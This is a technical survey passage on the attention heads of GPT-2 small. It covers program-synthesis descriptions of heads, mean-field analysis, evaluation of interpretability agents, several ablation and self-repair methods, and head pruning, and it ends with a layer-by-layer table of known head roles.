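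Merullo and colleagues did this for several links in the IOI circuit. They first split each head's matrix into 64 components, each reading from one direction and writing to one direction. One component of L8H6 matched the queries of L9H9 far better than the rest, scoring five standard deviations above the average. Two components of L3H0 stood out similarly for the values of S-inhibition heads. The method did not find the link from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads, which both the kernel and Wang's map recovered.

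They then deleted the best-matching component of each S-inhibition head from the weights, one head at a time, and measured how much more L9H9 attended to the indirect object than to the first mention of the subject. The difference generally fell by 7% to 14%, though deleting the component from L7H3 had little effect. This is good evidence that the model uses these channels, particularly since each edit removed only one of a head's 64 components.

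To learn what one channel carries, Merullo and colleagues replaced L8H10's output with vectors along the direction its component writes to. The vector's sign determined whether L9H9 avoided the first or second name in the sentence, regardless of which name was the right answer. Components from random heads did not have this effect. The channel therefore carries the position signal identified in the original IOI study.

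These tests still depended on earlier work, because Merullo and colleagues chose heads that path patching had already connected. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) instead looked for the signals that heads exchange while the model processes IOI prompts. They found that a signal usually involves only a few of the directions obtained by decomposing a head's attention matrix. They could therefore separate the signals from the rest of the residual stream and trace them between heads, including along redundant paths that earlier studies had described in less detail.

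## Programs and averages that describe every head

The survey of autoencoder features relied on one person reading ten features per head. Two projects from 2026 describe all 144 heads automatically. In one, a language model writes a short program that predicts where each head attends. The other averages each head's attention over a large body of text and measures how much the head differs from that average.

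### Writing a program for a head

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) ran GPT-2 small and three other models on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and recorded the attention patterns. For each head, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a sample of the attention weights on several sentences and asked for a Python function that takes a text and returns the full pattern. The function could use standard language tools, such as one that finds the verb in a sentence. They compared the function's output with the real pattern, showed Claude the cases where the function did best and worst, asked for one revision and kept the better version. The 1,664 final programs, one for each head in the four models, cost about $150 in all.

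One sentence in the prompt for L0H1 is "He followed me everywhere!" Lily said with a smile. In this sentence, nearly every token puts almost all its attention on itself. A program that always attends to the current token would fit the sentence very well, because no word in it repeats. But the program would miss the head's known role, which is to move attention to an earlier copy of a word when the word repeats.

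### How well the programs fit

Hayes and colleagues scored each program by intersection over union (IoU). At every pair of positions, they took the smaller of the real and predicted weights and the larger of the two, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a program always attends to the first token, and a head has the following invented weights on "Ann met Bob":

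| From | Head | Program | Sum of smaller values | Sum of larger values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| met | 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Bob | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Total | | | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The IoU is 2.5/3.5, or 71%. IoU is a stricter measure than the share of attention that the program puts in the right place, which is 2.5 out of 3, or 83%. If that share is *s*, the IoU is *s*/(2 − *s*).

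Hayes and colleagues matched each head in GPT-2 small with the program that had the highest IoU, choosing from the programs written for all of the model's heads. The mean IoU was 69%, or about 82% of the attention in the right place. In a comparison in their appendix, the mean for the best programs was lower, at 61%, and the mean for the programs written for the heads themselves was 46%. For 138 of the 144 heads, Claude had written the best program for a different head.

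With 144 programs to choose from, another head's program will often fit a head slightly better than its own does. But a 15-point gap suggests that many programs described their own heads poorly and that a few general ones fit many heads fairly well. A head's best program is therefore more like a rough category than an explanation of that head.

### Programs that attend to the first token

Many of the programs that fit heads in GPT-2 small well attend mostly to the first token, because a head's attention goes there when no other token draws it. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* measured this pattern on 300 passages of English, mathematics and code. In layers 3 to 10 (4 to 11 in the paper's numbering, which starts at 1), tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first position 0.563 of their attention on average. The position causes this, not the word there. Erasing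 the first token's embedding left the average at 0.561, but replacing the first position's embedding with the second's cut it to 0.017. The first MLP turns the first position's embedding into a vector with three extreme values, which the keys of later heads respond to.

The resting pattern makes a high IoU easy to reach. If a head puts 85% of its attention on the first token, a program that attends only to that token scores 74%, which is above the model's average. The program doesn't describe the other 15% of the attention, which may account for everything the head contributes.

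Hayes and colleagues also had the language model sort the programs into six categories. First-token programs dominate the early layers, syntactic programs have a larger share in the middle layers, and programs about linguistic structure and discourse appear deeper in the model. Each head is given the category of its best available program, even if the fit is poor, so the categories are probably least reliable in the early layers, which were generally the hardest to fit.

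The choice of text also limits what the programs can describe. Simple stories contain few web addresses, years or long repeated passages. Induction heads would therefore be mostly inactive on them, and the programs would not show that L10H2 helps to complete web addresses.

### Replacing heads with programs

Hayes and colleagues then inserted the programs into the running models. Each program supplied a head's attention weights, while the head's own OV circuit still determined what the head wrote. They replaced the best-fitted heads first, and could replace as many as 25% of heads while perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose by only 16%, equivalent to a rise in loss of about 0.15. The figure is not specific to GPT-2 small, and the test text was again TinyStories.

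They also tried six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. Replacing up to 30% to 40% of the heads (43 to 58 in GPT-2 small) did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the four models. As a control, they replaced heads with random programs from the wrong categories. The table gives GPT-2 small's accuracy in this control.

| Test | Guessing | 25% of heads replaced | 50% of heads replaced |
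|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 26.8% | 23.2% |
| PIQA | 50% | 56.3% | 50.8% |
| SciQ | 25% | 38.5% | 36.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 31.0% | 32.2% |
| Social IQA | 33% | 37.0% | 36.2% |
| COPA | 50% | 52.7% | 56.0% |

When a quarter of its heads ran wrong programs, the model did little better than guessing on every test except SciQ. The attention pattern of a replaced head therefore matters, but this does not show that the right program captures the head's function. A wrong program can make a resting head write something it normally would not, which lowers performance even if the head could have been removed without harm. The categories also overlap so much that they failed the researchers' check for separation, so some "wrong" programs may have been nearly right.

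Hayes and colleagues concluded that their method almost completely captures the function of up to 30% to 40% of heads. That conclusion is too strong because the heads that programs fit best are often at rest, and the model might do nearly as well without them. Pruning is therefore an important baseline. The researchers suggested that a pruning effect might explain why some models improved slightly after programs replaced a few heads. They also acknowledged that many high-scoring programs are simple and that a substantial fraction of heads score below 60%.

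### Predicting a head from its average

Adler and colleagues used mean-field analysis, which requires no hypothesis about any head. They ran GPT-2 small on about two million tokens of web text and recorded the average attention each head gives from one token type to another. A token type is an entry in the vocabulary, so every occurrence of "gave" in the text belongs to the same type.

Suppose that when a head attends from "gave" in texts containing "John", it puts 0.3 of its attention on "John" on average. The corresponding averages are 0.3 for "Mary" and 0.2 for "gave" itself. In a text with only these three words, the method rescales the averages to sum to one, which gives weights of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. It then multiplies each weight by the average vector the head writes when it attends to that word, and adds the results. The sum is the head's mean-field prediction, which does not depend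 on word order.

If the head puts 0.9 of its attention on "Mary" because of something earlier in the text, its output will differ from the prediction. The mean-field deviation is one minus the cosine of the angle between the real and predicted outputs, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. A deviation can arise because the head attends to unusual places or because the tokens it attends to carry unusual information. Adler and colleagues measured these two parts separately.

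Averages can predict the model's average residual stream closely, but they are a poor substitute for the heads on individual texts. Starting only from the token embeddings, a calculation using the average attention and the model's weights predicted the average residual stream for each of the 1,000 most common token types. The predictions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.907 with the real averages across the layers. Replacing every head's output with the output predicted from averages at the last position of 60 web passages raised the loss by 2.36, which is like cutting the probability of the correct token to about a tenth. On prompts that required induction, the loss rose by 9.19.

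### The most predictable heads

To rank the heads, Adler and colleagues averaged the real and predicted outputs over all texts for each token type before comparing them. Differences whose direction varies from text to text cancel out, so the score reflects only systematic ones. The rankings from two separate halves of the text had a correlation of 0.999.

L0H1 had the lowest deviation, at 0.001, followed by L0H5 (0.003), L0H3 (0.004), L1H11 (0.009) and L0H4 (0.017). The fifteen lowest-scoring heads also include L0H7, L0H8 and L0H10, for a total of seven from layer 0. The other eight are in layers 1 to 4.

 

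A head with a low score can still use context. The fifteen include the three duplicate-token heads of the IOI circuit (L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0) and the three heads that Balogh proposed as membership testers (L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11). The method adds up a head's attention to all tokens of the same type. When L0H1 moves its attention from the current "John" to an earlier one, the total for "John" stays the same, so the method cannot detect the behavior L0H1 is known for.

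Previous-token heads such as L2H5 also score low, for a different reason. The average attention predicts them badly on any one text, but over many texts their output for a token type is an average over the tokens that tend to precede it.

A head with a low score can still be important. Adler and colleagues removed each head in turn from their prediction of the average residual stream. Four of the six most predictable heads (L0H1, L0H3, L0H5 and L1H11) were among the eight whose removal worsened that prediction the most.

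### The heads that deviate most

| Group | Heads, with rank by deviation |
|---|---|
| Position | L1H8 (1), L1H2 (2), L1H3 (3), L2H7 (5), L1H10 (7) |
| Content | L5H2 (6), L9H8 (8), L8H3 (14), L6H8 (16) |
| Induction | L5H5 (9), L6H9 (15), L7H10 (17) |
| Name movers and backups | L9H9 (11), L9H6 (12), L10H6 (13), L10H0 (18), L10H10 (20) |
| No clear role | L6H2 (4), L0H11 (10), L9H4 (19) |

The ranking recovers only some of the known heads. Seven of the 26 IOI heads are in the top twenty, where between three and four would be expected by chance. All three regular name movers are there, but none of the S-inhibition heads or negative name movers are. L5H1 and L7H2, two of the five strongest induction heads, are also missing. Ordinary text rarely contains the repetition that activates them. When Adler and colleagues repeated passages of real text, deviation increased most in L5H1, L7H2, L7H10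 and L6H9.

The eight highest-ranked heads had no established role, and the best new evidence concerns the five position heads. For a given token type, position accounts for 90% to 99% of the variation in their output. Three of them, L1H3, L1H8 and L2H7, attend mainly to the start-of-text marker. Its value is the same at every position they attend from, so they write position by varying how much they attend to it. L1H3 and L1H8 attend to it less as the text goes on, while L2H7 attends to it more.

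Removing the positional part of the five heads' output raised the loss by 0.0117, compared with 0.0003 for removing the same directions from other layer 1 heads. The loss rose most for tokens inside numbers, and attention patterns changed most in layer 2. The five heads write position mostly in directions that the original embeddings do not use, so they may supply some of the rewritten positional information that previous-token heads appear to need.

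A high overlap score can also be misleading for these heads. A program that always attends to the first token could score well on L1H3 but miss the small changes in attention weight that carry the head's signal.

The labels for the four content heads are much weaker. For each head, Adler and colleagues took the eight places in 600,000 tokens where it deviated most and decoded the deviation into words. For L9H8, all eight gave the document's subject, such as "Trump", "Ivanka" and "Melania" for a passage about Trump's chief of staff. The evidence is less consistent for L5H2 (expressions of degree or limitation), L8H3 (lists and parallel phrases) and L6H8 (phrases like "as quickly as I could"), and many of the decoded words for L6H8 make no sense. The researchers do not claim that these descriptions are complete or highly accurate.

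When they compared averages for token types, L6H2 seemed to respond to months, but they rejected that label because the head's deviation on individual months was no higher than elsewhere. They also could not confirm the human survey's label for L9H4.

### Published labels as an answer key

When researchers check a new method's results against known heads, they assume that the published labels are correct and complete. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined that assumption in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that designs experiments and describes what each component of a known circuit does. A second model, GPT-5, then matched these descriptions with those in the original papers. The six test cases included the IOI and acronym heads of GPT-2 small.

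The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that read one fixed set of results and ran no experiments. Some disagreements with the papers pointed to problems in the labels. In Pythia-160M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, researchers had called L2H6 a previous-token head. On 150 ordinary texts, the head gave its highest attention weight to the previous token only 42% of the time. Several previous-token labels in GPT-2 small may have the same problem, since only L4H11 attends almost exclusively to the previous token.

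A second problem is that Claude already knew much of the IOI circuit. When asked about the circuit without any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles mostly correctly, although it wrongly included L1H4 and L2H2 among the duplicate-token heads. This prior knowledge was easy to miss because Claude did not mention recognizing the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms.

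Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the results were shuffled, so the agent did use the evidence. Below that level accuracy changed little, which could mean either that the agent discounted the shuffled results or that it remembered the answer. Hayes and colleagues' prompts for writing programs also named the model and the head, so memory could have influenced the programs. It could not have inflated their scores, because those came from comparing the programs with real attention.

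Haklay and colleagues proposed a swap test as an alternative to published labels. If two heads do the same thing, exchanging their QK weights, or their OV weights, should barely change the model's predictions. They used the size of the change as the distance between two heads and calculated a silhouette score from these distances. The score is near 1 if heads are much closer to their own group than to any other, near 0 if they are on the border between groups, and negative if they are closer to another group.

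The published IOI classes scored 0.21, while random groups scored −0.28 and the agent's groups averaged 0.03. The published classes therefore reflect real similarities but are far from cleanly separated. The test used only 40 IOI prompts, so it cannot show whether heads in the same class also behave alike on other text.

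## Removing heads and measuring the damage

To find out which heads GPT-2 small needs, researchers remove them and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Knowing a head's role isn't enough to tell, because the model may easily do without a head whose role is clear, or need one that nobody can describe. The measured damage depends heavily on how researchers remove a head and on how the rest of the model responds.

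### Three ways to remove a head

Zero ablation and mean ablation can rank the same two heads in opposite orders. Suppose head A writes (10, 0) at every position of every text, while head B writes (0, 1) on half of all texts and (0, −1) on the other half. Zero ablation sets each output to zero, which moves the residual stream by 10 units for A and 1 unit for B, so A will probably look more important. Mean ablation replaces each output with the head's average, which changes nothing for A, whose output is constant, but still moves the stream by 1 unit for B. Zero ablation therefore also measures how much the model depends on a head's constant output, which mean ablation leaves out.

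Pattern-preserving ablation separates a head's effect on where later heads attend from its other effects. Researchers first run the model and record where every head attends. They then run it again with one head's output set to zero, while forcing every head to attend as it did in the first run. The removal can still change the content that later heads move and what the MLPs compute.

The previous-token head L4H11 and the S-inhibition head L8H10 contribute to their known tasks mainly by changing where later heads attend, so pattern-preserving ablation would make them look much less important on those tasks than zero ablation does. The name mover L9H9 would look about equally important under both, because it copies a name almost directly to the output.

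### A score from gradients

Researchers were removing heads from other models before they studied GPT-2 small in this way. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested a translation model and BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. They multiplied each head's output by a number ξ, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is gone. A head's importance score is

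I = average over texts of |∂L/∂ξ|

where L is the loss and the derivative is taken at ξ = 1. By the chain rule, the derivative is the dot product of the head's output with the gradient of the loss at that output. One forward and one backward pass per text therefore give the scores of all the heads, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each head.

The absolute value prevents derivatives with opposite signs from canceling out across texts. If the derivative is −0.02 on one text and 0.02 on another, removing the head would hurt the first prediction and help the second by about the same amount. The average derivative is 0, but the score is 0.02. The estimate assumes that the loss changes in a straight line as ξ falls from 1 to 0. If other heads take over only when ξ is close to 0, the slope at 1 will overstate the damage.

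When Michel and colleagues zeroed the translation model's 96 encoder heads one at a time, only eight of the removals significantly changed translation quality, and four of those improved it. When they removed heads cumulatively in order of increasing score, they could delete 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance noticeably dropped. This order worked better than one based on the measured effect of removing each head alone. This may be because when two heads can replace each other, removing either one does little damage, even if removing both would do much more.

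These percentages do not apply to GPT-2 small, which has to predict every next token, while BERT only had to classify how two sentences were related. Ablation has since become routine on language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* used more than 50,000 head ablations in 34 transformers.

### One head at a time

In *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models*, Ryu (2023) zeroed each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in turn and measured the model's predictions on the 41 sentences of Hans Christian Andersen's story "The Money Box". Removing L0H10 raised what Ryu calls perplexity from 5.47 to 7.27. The change was below 0.1 for 95% of the heads.

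These figures are in bits per token because Ryu defined perplexity as the average surprisal, −log₂ of the probability of the correct token. Ordinary perplexity is 2 raised to this average, so it rose from about 44 to 154. Removing this head made the correct tokens about 3.5 times less probable on average.

The other heads matter more than the 95% figure suggests. A rise of 0.1 bit increases ordinary perplexity by 7%, so a head whose removal raised it by 5% would still appear harmless. About seven heads must have changed the result by more than 0.1 bit, but Ryu discusses only L0H10. A single children's story is also too small a sample to reveal heads that matter for web addresses, code or long repeated passages.

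Ryu looked for heads that track whether a noun suits a verb, as "plate" suits "shattered" but "letter" does not. Ryu selected the heads that attended more from the verb to a plausible noun than to an implausible one in more than 70% of comparisons. L1H6 and L5H10 did so in 95% of comparisons, while L0H10 passed the threshold without its attention pattern standing out. But when Ryu removed the selected heads one at a time, removing L0H10 caused the largest drop in the model's preference for plausible nouns grammatically linked to the verb. On the same sentences, removing L0H10 alone raised the verb's surprisal by 2.79 bits, while removing 18 random heads together raised it by an average of 1.89 bits.

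Ryu concluded that L0H10 contributes to prediction in general and is not specialized for plausibility. This may be because of its effect on the first MLP. McDougall and colleagues found that later parts of the model rely more on that MLP's output than on the original embedding to identify a token. When they deleted the embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP, the loss on web text fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Among the attention heads, only those in layer 0 can change the first MLP's input, and L0H10 mostly attends to the current token, so removing it could corrupt the model's representation of nearly every word. But Ryu used only zero ablation, so the damage might also come from losing a constant part of the head's output that the MLP depends on. Mean ablation of L0H10 on the same story would distinguish between the two explanations.

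Average loss also doesn't show how often a head makes predictions worse. McDougall and colleagues found that the direct effect of most heads in layers 9 to 11 worsens the prediction for more than a quarter of tokens. The direct effects of L8H10 and L9H5 do so for most tokens, although both heads help on average.

### The membership-testing heads

Balogh used zero and mean ablation on the heads proposed as membership testers, which attend strongly to earlier copies of a word. The test used 100 sentences that repeat a word and 100 that don't. Balogh compared the group with four induction heads, a number chosen to match the group's size, so the group evidently included L3H0 as well as L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11. The table gives the change in ordinary perplexity.

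| Heads removed | Method | Sentences with a repeat | Sentences without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four membership candidates | zero | +14.3% | −0.3% |
| Four membership candidates | mean | +9.3% | +13.0% |
| Four induction heads | zero | +151.5% | +212.2% |
| Four induction heads | mean | +1.5% | −0.1% |
| L0H1 alone | mean | +3.8% | +5.6% |
| L3H0 alone | mean | −0.2% | −0.5% |

On sentences with a repeat, the induction heads look ten times as important as the membership candidates under zero ablation, but only about a sixth as important under mean ablation. When induction heads have nothing to match, they attend to the first token and probably write nearly the same vector each time. Zero ablation removes that vector, while mean ablation keeps most of it.

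Induction is also of little use on these sentences. In "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine", it would wrongly predict "examined" after the second "doctor". But in Wang's experiment on random text with an exact repeat, mean-ablating five induction heads removed most of the gain from repetition. A head's importance therefore depends on the kind of text used to measure it.

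Under zero ablation, the membership candidates seem to matter only when a word repeats, as their label suggests. Under mean ablation, which Balogh considers more reliable, they matter at least as much when no word repeats. L0H1 and L0H5 attend to the current token by default, so their output normally carries information about that token to the first MLP. Mean ablation removes this information at every position, which would explain why it also does damage when no word repeats.

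Balogh's control is not much help in judging these numbers. For each candidate, Balogh removed a random head from the same layer and repeated the whole selection ten times. Under zero ablation, the results varied too much to interpret, possibly in part because L0H10 could be drawn as a control in layer 0. Under mean ablation, Balogh gave only the difference between the two kinds of sentence for the controls. It is therefore unclear whether +13.0% is a lot for four early heads.

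### Self-repair

A small ablation effect does not prove that a head does nothing, because later components may make up for its missing output. The backup name movers are the best-known example in GPT-2 small. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer led another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout was the cause, but this result shows that it cannot be the whole explanation.

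Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for single heads on ordinary text, in GPT-2 small and several other models. They replaced a head's output with its output on an unrelated text, a method called resample ablation, and looked at the logit of the correct next token. The head's direct effect is the part of that logit that it supplies itself. They defined

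self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The ablation alone would show only 40% of the head's contribution.

For each head, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, and they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that no single percentage describes it well. On some tokens the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

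Part of the repair involves no other head or MLP. If removing a head shrinks the residual stream, the final LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. With S as the divisor before the ablation and S′ after it, and with no other component responding, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The logit falls by less than 0.5 because the 2% change in the divisor offsets almost two-fifths of the head's contribution.

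Rushing and Nanda estimated that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. The figure is rough because they had to limit each token's share to between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating. The ablation method also matters. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, LayerNorm's divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation can therefore hide damage by shrinking the residual stream, but it can also exaggerate damage by deleting a useful constant.

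Later components can also compensate by no longer counteracting the head. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and an MLP neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP often produced much of this compensation, and that the neurons involved differed between prompts. Copy suppression in L10H7 has a similar effect on IOI.

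McDougall and colleagues calculated from the weights that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers have copied it, so they attend to it more once the name movers are removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that the residual stream contains a draft of the prediction, which each layer revises, and that a head does a job only if no earlier head has done it. As evidence, they report that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, and do so on IOI when given the residual stream that the regular name movers read. If the hypothesis is right, the two groups are much the same kind of head in different layers. However, Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that other heads did not seem to compensate for the removal of previous-token and induction heads, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

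A head can also look unimportant without any repair if another head was already supplying the same information. This probably happens in induction with L4H11 and other members of its community. Ablating one head measures only what the model loses while all possible substitutes remain.

### Removing many heads at once

In May 2026, Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, ranked GPT-2 small's heads with a score derived from the Shapley value. In game theory, the Shapley value divides a group's total payoff among its members according to what each adds, averaged over all the orders in which they could join. Calculating it exactly for twelve heads requires a value for each of 4,096 subsets, so Bouchaffra kept only single heads and pairs within a layer:

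score of head i = Hᵢ + ½ × (sum of Iᵢⱼ over the other heads j in its layer)

Both terms come from the position that a head attends to most from each token, recorded on 500 school math problems from GSM8K. The entropy H measures how much this sequence of positions varies between problems. The mutual information I measures how much one head's sequence reveals about another's. Neither term uses the model's loss or the head's output.

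Bouchaffra then pruned the lowest-scoring heads in each layer and measured perplexity on GSM8K. Perplexity rose from 28.4 to 30.1 at the 5% level, 31.6 at 10% and 33.4 at 20%. Random pruning at 20% raised it to about 38.0, but below about 12% random pruning sometimes did better than pruning by score. The percentages are approximate; at the 5% level, for example, Bouchaffra removed one head per layer, which is 12 of 144, or 8.3%.

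The score seems to depend mostly on whether a head ever produces the same sequence on two problems, a flaw the paper does not discuss. If a head produces a different sequence on each of the 500 problems, its entropy is ln 500 = 6.215, the highest possible value. Two such heads also have a mutual information of 6.215, even if they are unrelated, because either sequence identifies the problem. Bouchaffra reports almost exactly this value for nearly every pair of heads in the first layer of BERT, and values from 5.4 to 6.2 in layer 0 of GPT-2 small.

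In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (October 2026), Faumi and Sumanathilaka deleted far more of the same model's heads. They removed 30%, 50% or 70%, starting with the heads that had the smallest query weights, and compared this with removing random heads from each layer. They did not retrain the model afterward. The table gives perplexity on TinyStories and the share of IOI sentences where the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

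| Heads removed | Smallest query weights: perplexity | IOI accuracy | Random: perplexity | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 94.8% | 11.5 | 94.8% |
| 30% | 23.4 | 51.4% | 140.1 | 36.4% |
| 50% | 41.2 | 45.7% | 140.7 | 31.0% |
| 70% | 83.8 | 47.9% | 538.4 | 41.6% |

With 30% of the heads (43) removed, the model did no better than chance at choosing between the two names. The pruning rule had removed 10 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, not many more than the eight expected by chance. These included both negative name movers, one of which, L10H7, is the most thoroughly explained head in the model. L9H6 and L9H9 remained, but the name movers' direct contribution fell to 9% of its original value. At 50%, all the regular, negative and backup name movers had been removed.

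Random pruning instead reduced IOI accuracy to well below one half, so the model tended to choose the wrong name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this to random pruning also removing the earlier heads that direct the name movers' attention, while some name movers survive and copy the wrong name. Pruning MLP neurons can also make the model favor the wrong name. When they removed 30% of the neurons, chosen by the size of their input weights, all 26 heads in the circuit remained, but L9H6 put 0.65 of its attention on the repeated name and 0.05 on the right one. Accuracy fell to 17.7%, the worst result in the study. Perplexity was 74.6, about half that of the model with 30% random head pruning, so it did not reflect how badly the circuit had failed.

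The results for random removal come from a single seed, and perplexity was almost the same at 30% and 50% removal, so one or two essential heads may account for most of the damage. L0H10 is a likely candidate, because removing it alone multiplied perplexity by 3.5 on Andersen's story.

Replacing a quarter of the heads with Hayes and colleagues' programs raised perplexity by 16% on the same kind of stories, which is fairly good compared with these pruning results. The comparison favors the programs, though, because small query weights are a poor predictor of which heads the model can do without, and zeroing heads is a disruptive way to remove them. A fair test would mean-ablate exactly the heads that the programs replaced.

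Faumi and Sumanathilaka also tested the greater-than task, where accuracy fell from 94.0% to 66.1%, 53.5% and 17.7% as they removed the heads with the smallest query weights. They attribute this task to six heads, including L0H1. Only one of them, L9H1, is among the seven that Hanna and colleagues identified, so Faumi and Sumanathilaka's results for individual heads on this task are hard to use.

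### Is L0H1 important?

L0H1 was the most selective head in Balogh's test for repeated words, but Bouchaffra's score ranked it last in its layer, so Bouchaffra pruned it at every pruning level.

The two results are compatible because neither measures how much the model depends on the head. Selectivity is a ratio of attention weights, and could be just as high if no later component used L0H1's output. Bouchaffra's score is low for heads whose attention is predictable, and L0H1's is very predictable. It usually attends most to the current token, so on a text where no repeated token gets more attention, its sequence of most-attended positions is 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Two problems of the same length can then give the same sequence, which lowers the entropy. By this reasoning, L0H3 should also score low, because it attends to its own position even more consistently. Bouchaffra mentions only L0H1,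 so the explanation may be incomplete.

The only direct measurement is Balogh's ablation of L0H1 alone, which raised perplexity by 3.8% on sentences with a repeat and 5.6% on sentences without one. That is a substantial effect for one head of 144, but it equals only 0.05 to 0.08 bits per token, so L0H1 could easily be among the 95% of heads that seemed to make little difference in Ryu's test.

Bouchaffra's own results are compatible with L0H1 being important. Removing the first twelve heads raised perplexity by 6.0%, only slightly more than Balogh measured for L0H1 alone. The texts differ, but removing L0H1 could have done most of the damage and removing the other eleven almost none. Restoring only L0H1 to the pruned model would test this directly. If perplexity falls from 30.1 most of the way back to 28.4, pruning by the score removed one of the heads whose loss does the most damage. If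 perplexity barely moves, L0H1 is expendable on school mathematics, at least while its possible substitutes remain.

In that case, L0H5 would be the first substitute to check, because it also detects many kinds of repeats. Researchers could mean-ablate L0H1 and L0H5 separately and then together. If the joint effect were much larger than the sum of the separate effects, each head would be compensating for the loss of the other.

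None of these tests would show whether the model uses L0H1's ability to detect repeats, because removing the head also removes what it writes about the current token. A more selective test would keep L0H1 but force it to attend only to the current token. This would remove its signal that a word is repeated, while changing its output very little at words that have not occurred before. If the loss then rose at repeated words and the tokens after them, the model would be using the signal. If the loss stayed the same, even with L0H5 restricted in the same way, the damage in Balogh's ablation would have to come from something other than membership testing.

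## The heads layer by layer, with a count of known roles

Researchers have given 82 of the 144 heads at least one specific label. For 37 of these, they found a role by intervening on the model. L10H7 is the only head for which they have also measured how much of its effect on ordinary text an explanation covers.

### Rules for the count

Each head counts once, at the highest standard it meets. The four standards, from highest to lowest, are a general account, a task role, a pattern label and a feature label. A pattern label can also be based on one measured property, such as position, that accounts for most of the variation in a head's output. A feature label can also be based on passages where the head's output is unusual.

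This count excludes labels from methods that describe every head, because otherwise every head would have a label. These sources include a public spreadsheet with the survey's brief notes on all 144 heads, the Python programs of Hayes and colleagues, and the communities in Wang's map. The count also doesn't assign task roles based on experiments on whole groups. For example, Wang ablated L7H2 only together with the other four leading induction heads, which doesn't show what L7H2 itself contributed, so the count uses its pattern label.

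The published lists of known heads differ slightly. Yamagiwa and colleagues annotated 36 heads and credited the IOI study with two, L2H9 and L11H3, that are not among the 26 heads Wang and colleagues describe in its text. They also left out four of those 26 (L0H10, L5H8, L5H9 and L9H0). The count here follows the text of the IOI study, so L11H3 has only a feature label, although Yamagiwa and colleagues list it as a backup name mover.

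### Layers 0 to 3

Each head in the tables below is counted under its leftmost filled column, except L10H7, which is counted as a general account. The task name shows which study a finding comes from: IOI is from Wang and colleagues, acronyms from García-Carrasco and colleagues, greater-than from Hanna and colleagues, series from Lan and colleagues, and weekdays from Gould, Ho and colleagues.

Labels with a number come from Yamagiwa and colleagues, and the number is the head's average attention weight on repeated random tokens. "Membership" and "whole prefix" are Balogh's labels, and "position" is from Adler and colleagues. "Plausible nouns" marks the two heads with the strongest preference in Ryu's test. The feature labels are from the survey by Kissane and colleagues, except those for L5H2, L6H8, L8H3 and L9H8, which are from Adler and colleagues.

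| Head | Task role | Pattern label | Feature label |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | IOI: duplicate-token | duplicate-token 0.133, identity 0.918, membership | variants of "of" |
| L0H3 | – | identity 0.966 | – |
| L0H4 | – | identity 0.826 | – |
| L0H5 | – | duplicate-token 0.703, identity 0.639, membership | repeated tokens |
| L0H8 | – | – | subject of the text, such as cars |
| L0H9 | – | – | long-range context, such as headlines |
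| L0H10 | IOI: duplicate-token, fuzzy | identity 0.235 | – |
| L1H0 | acronyms: passes information between words | – | – |
| L1H2 | – | position | – |
| L1H3 | – | position | – |
| L1H5 | series: links members of a series | – | succession or pairs |
| L1H6 | – | plausible nouns | – |
| L1H8 | – | position | long-range context |
| L1H10 | – | position | – |
| L1H11 | – | identity 0.900, membership | – |
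| L2H0 | – | – | phrases after "not", "just" or "never" |
| L2H2 | IOI: previous-token; acronyms: passes information between words | previous-token 0.485 | – |
| L2H3 | – | – | phrases after "both", "every" or "after" |
| L2H5 | – | previous-token 0.339 | directions and logical relations |
| L2H7 | – | position | several kinds of context |
| L2H9 | – | previous-token 0.362 | an entity and what it did |
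| L3H0 | IOI: duplicate-token | duplicate-token 0.660, identity 0.163, whole prefix | repeated tokens |
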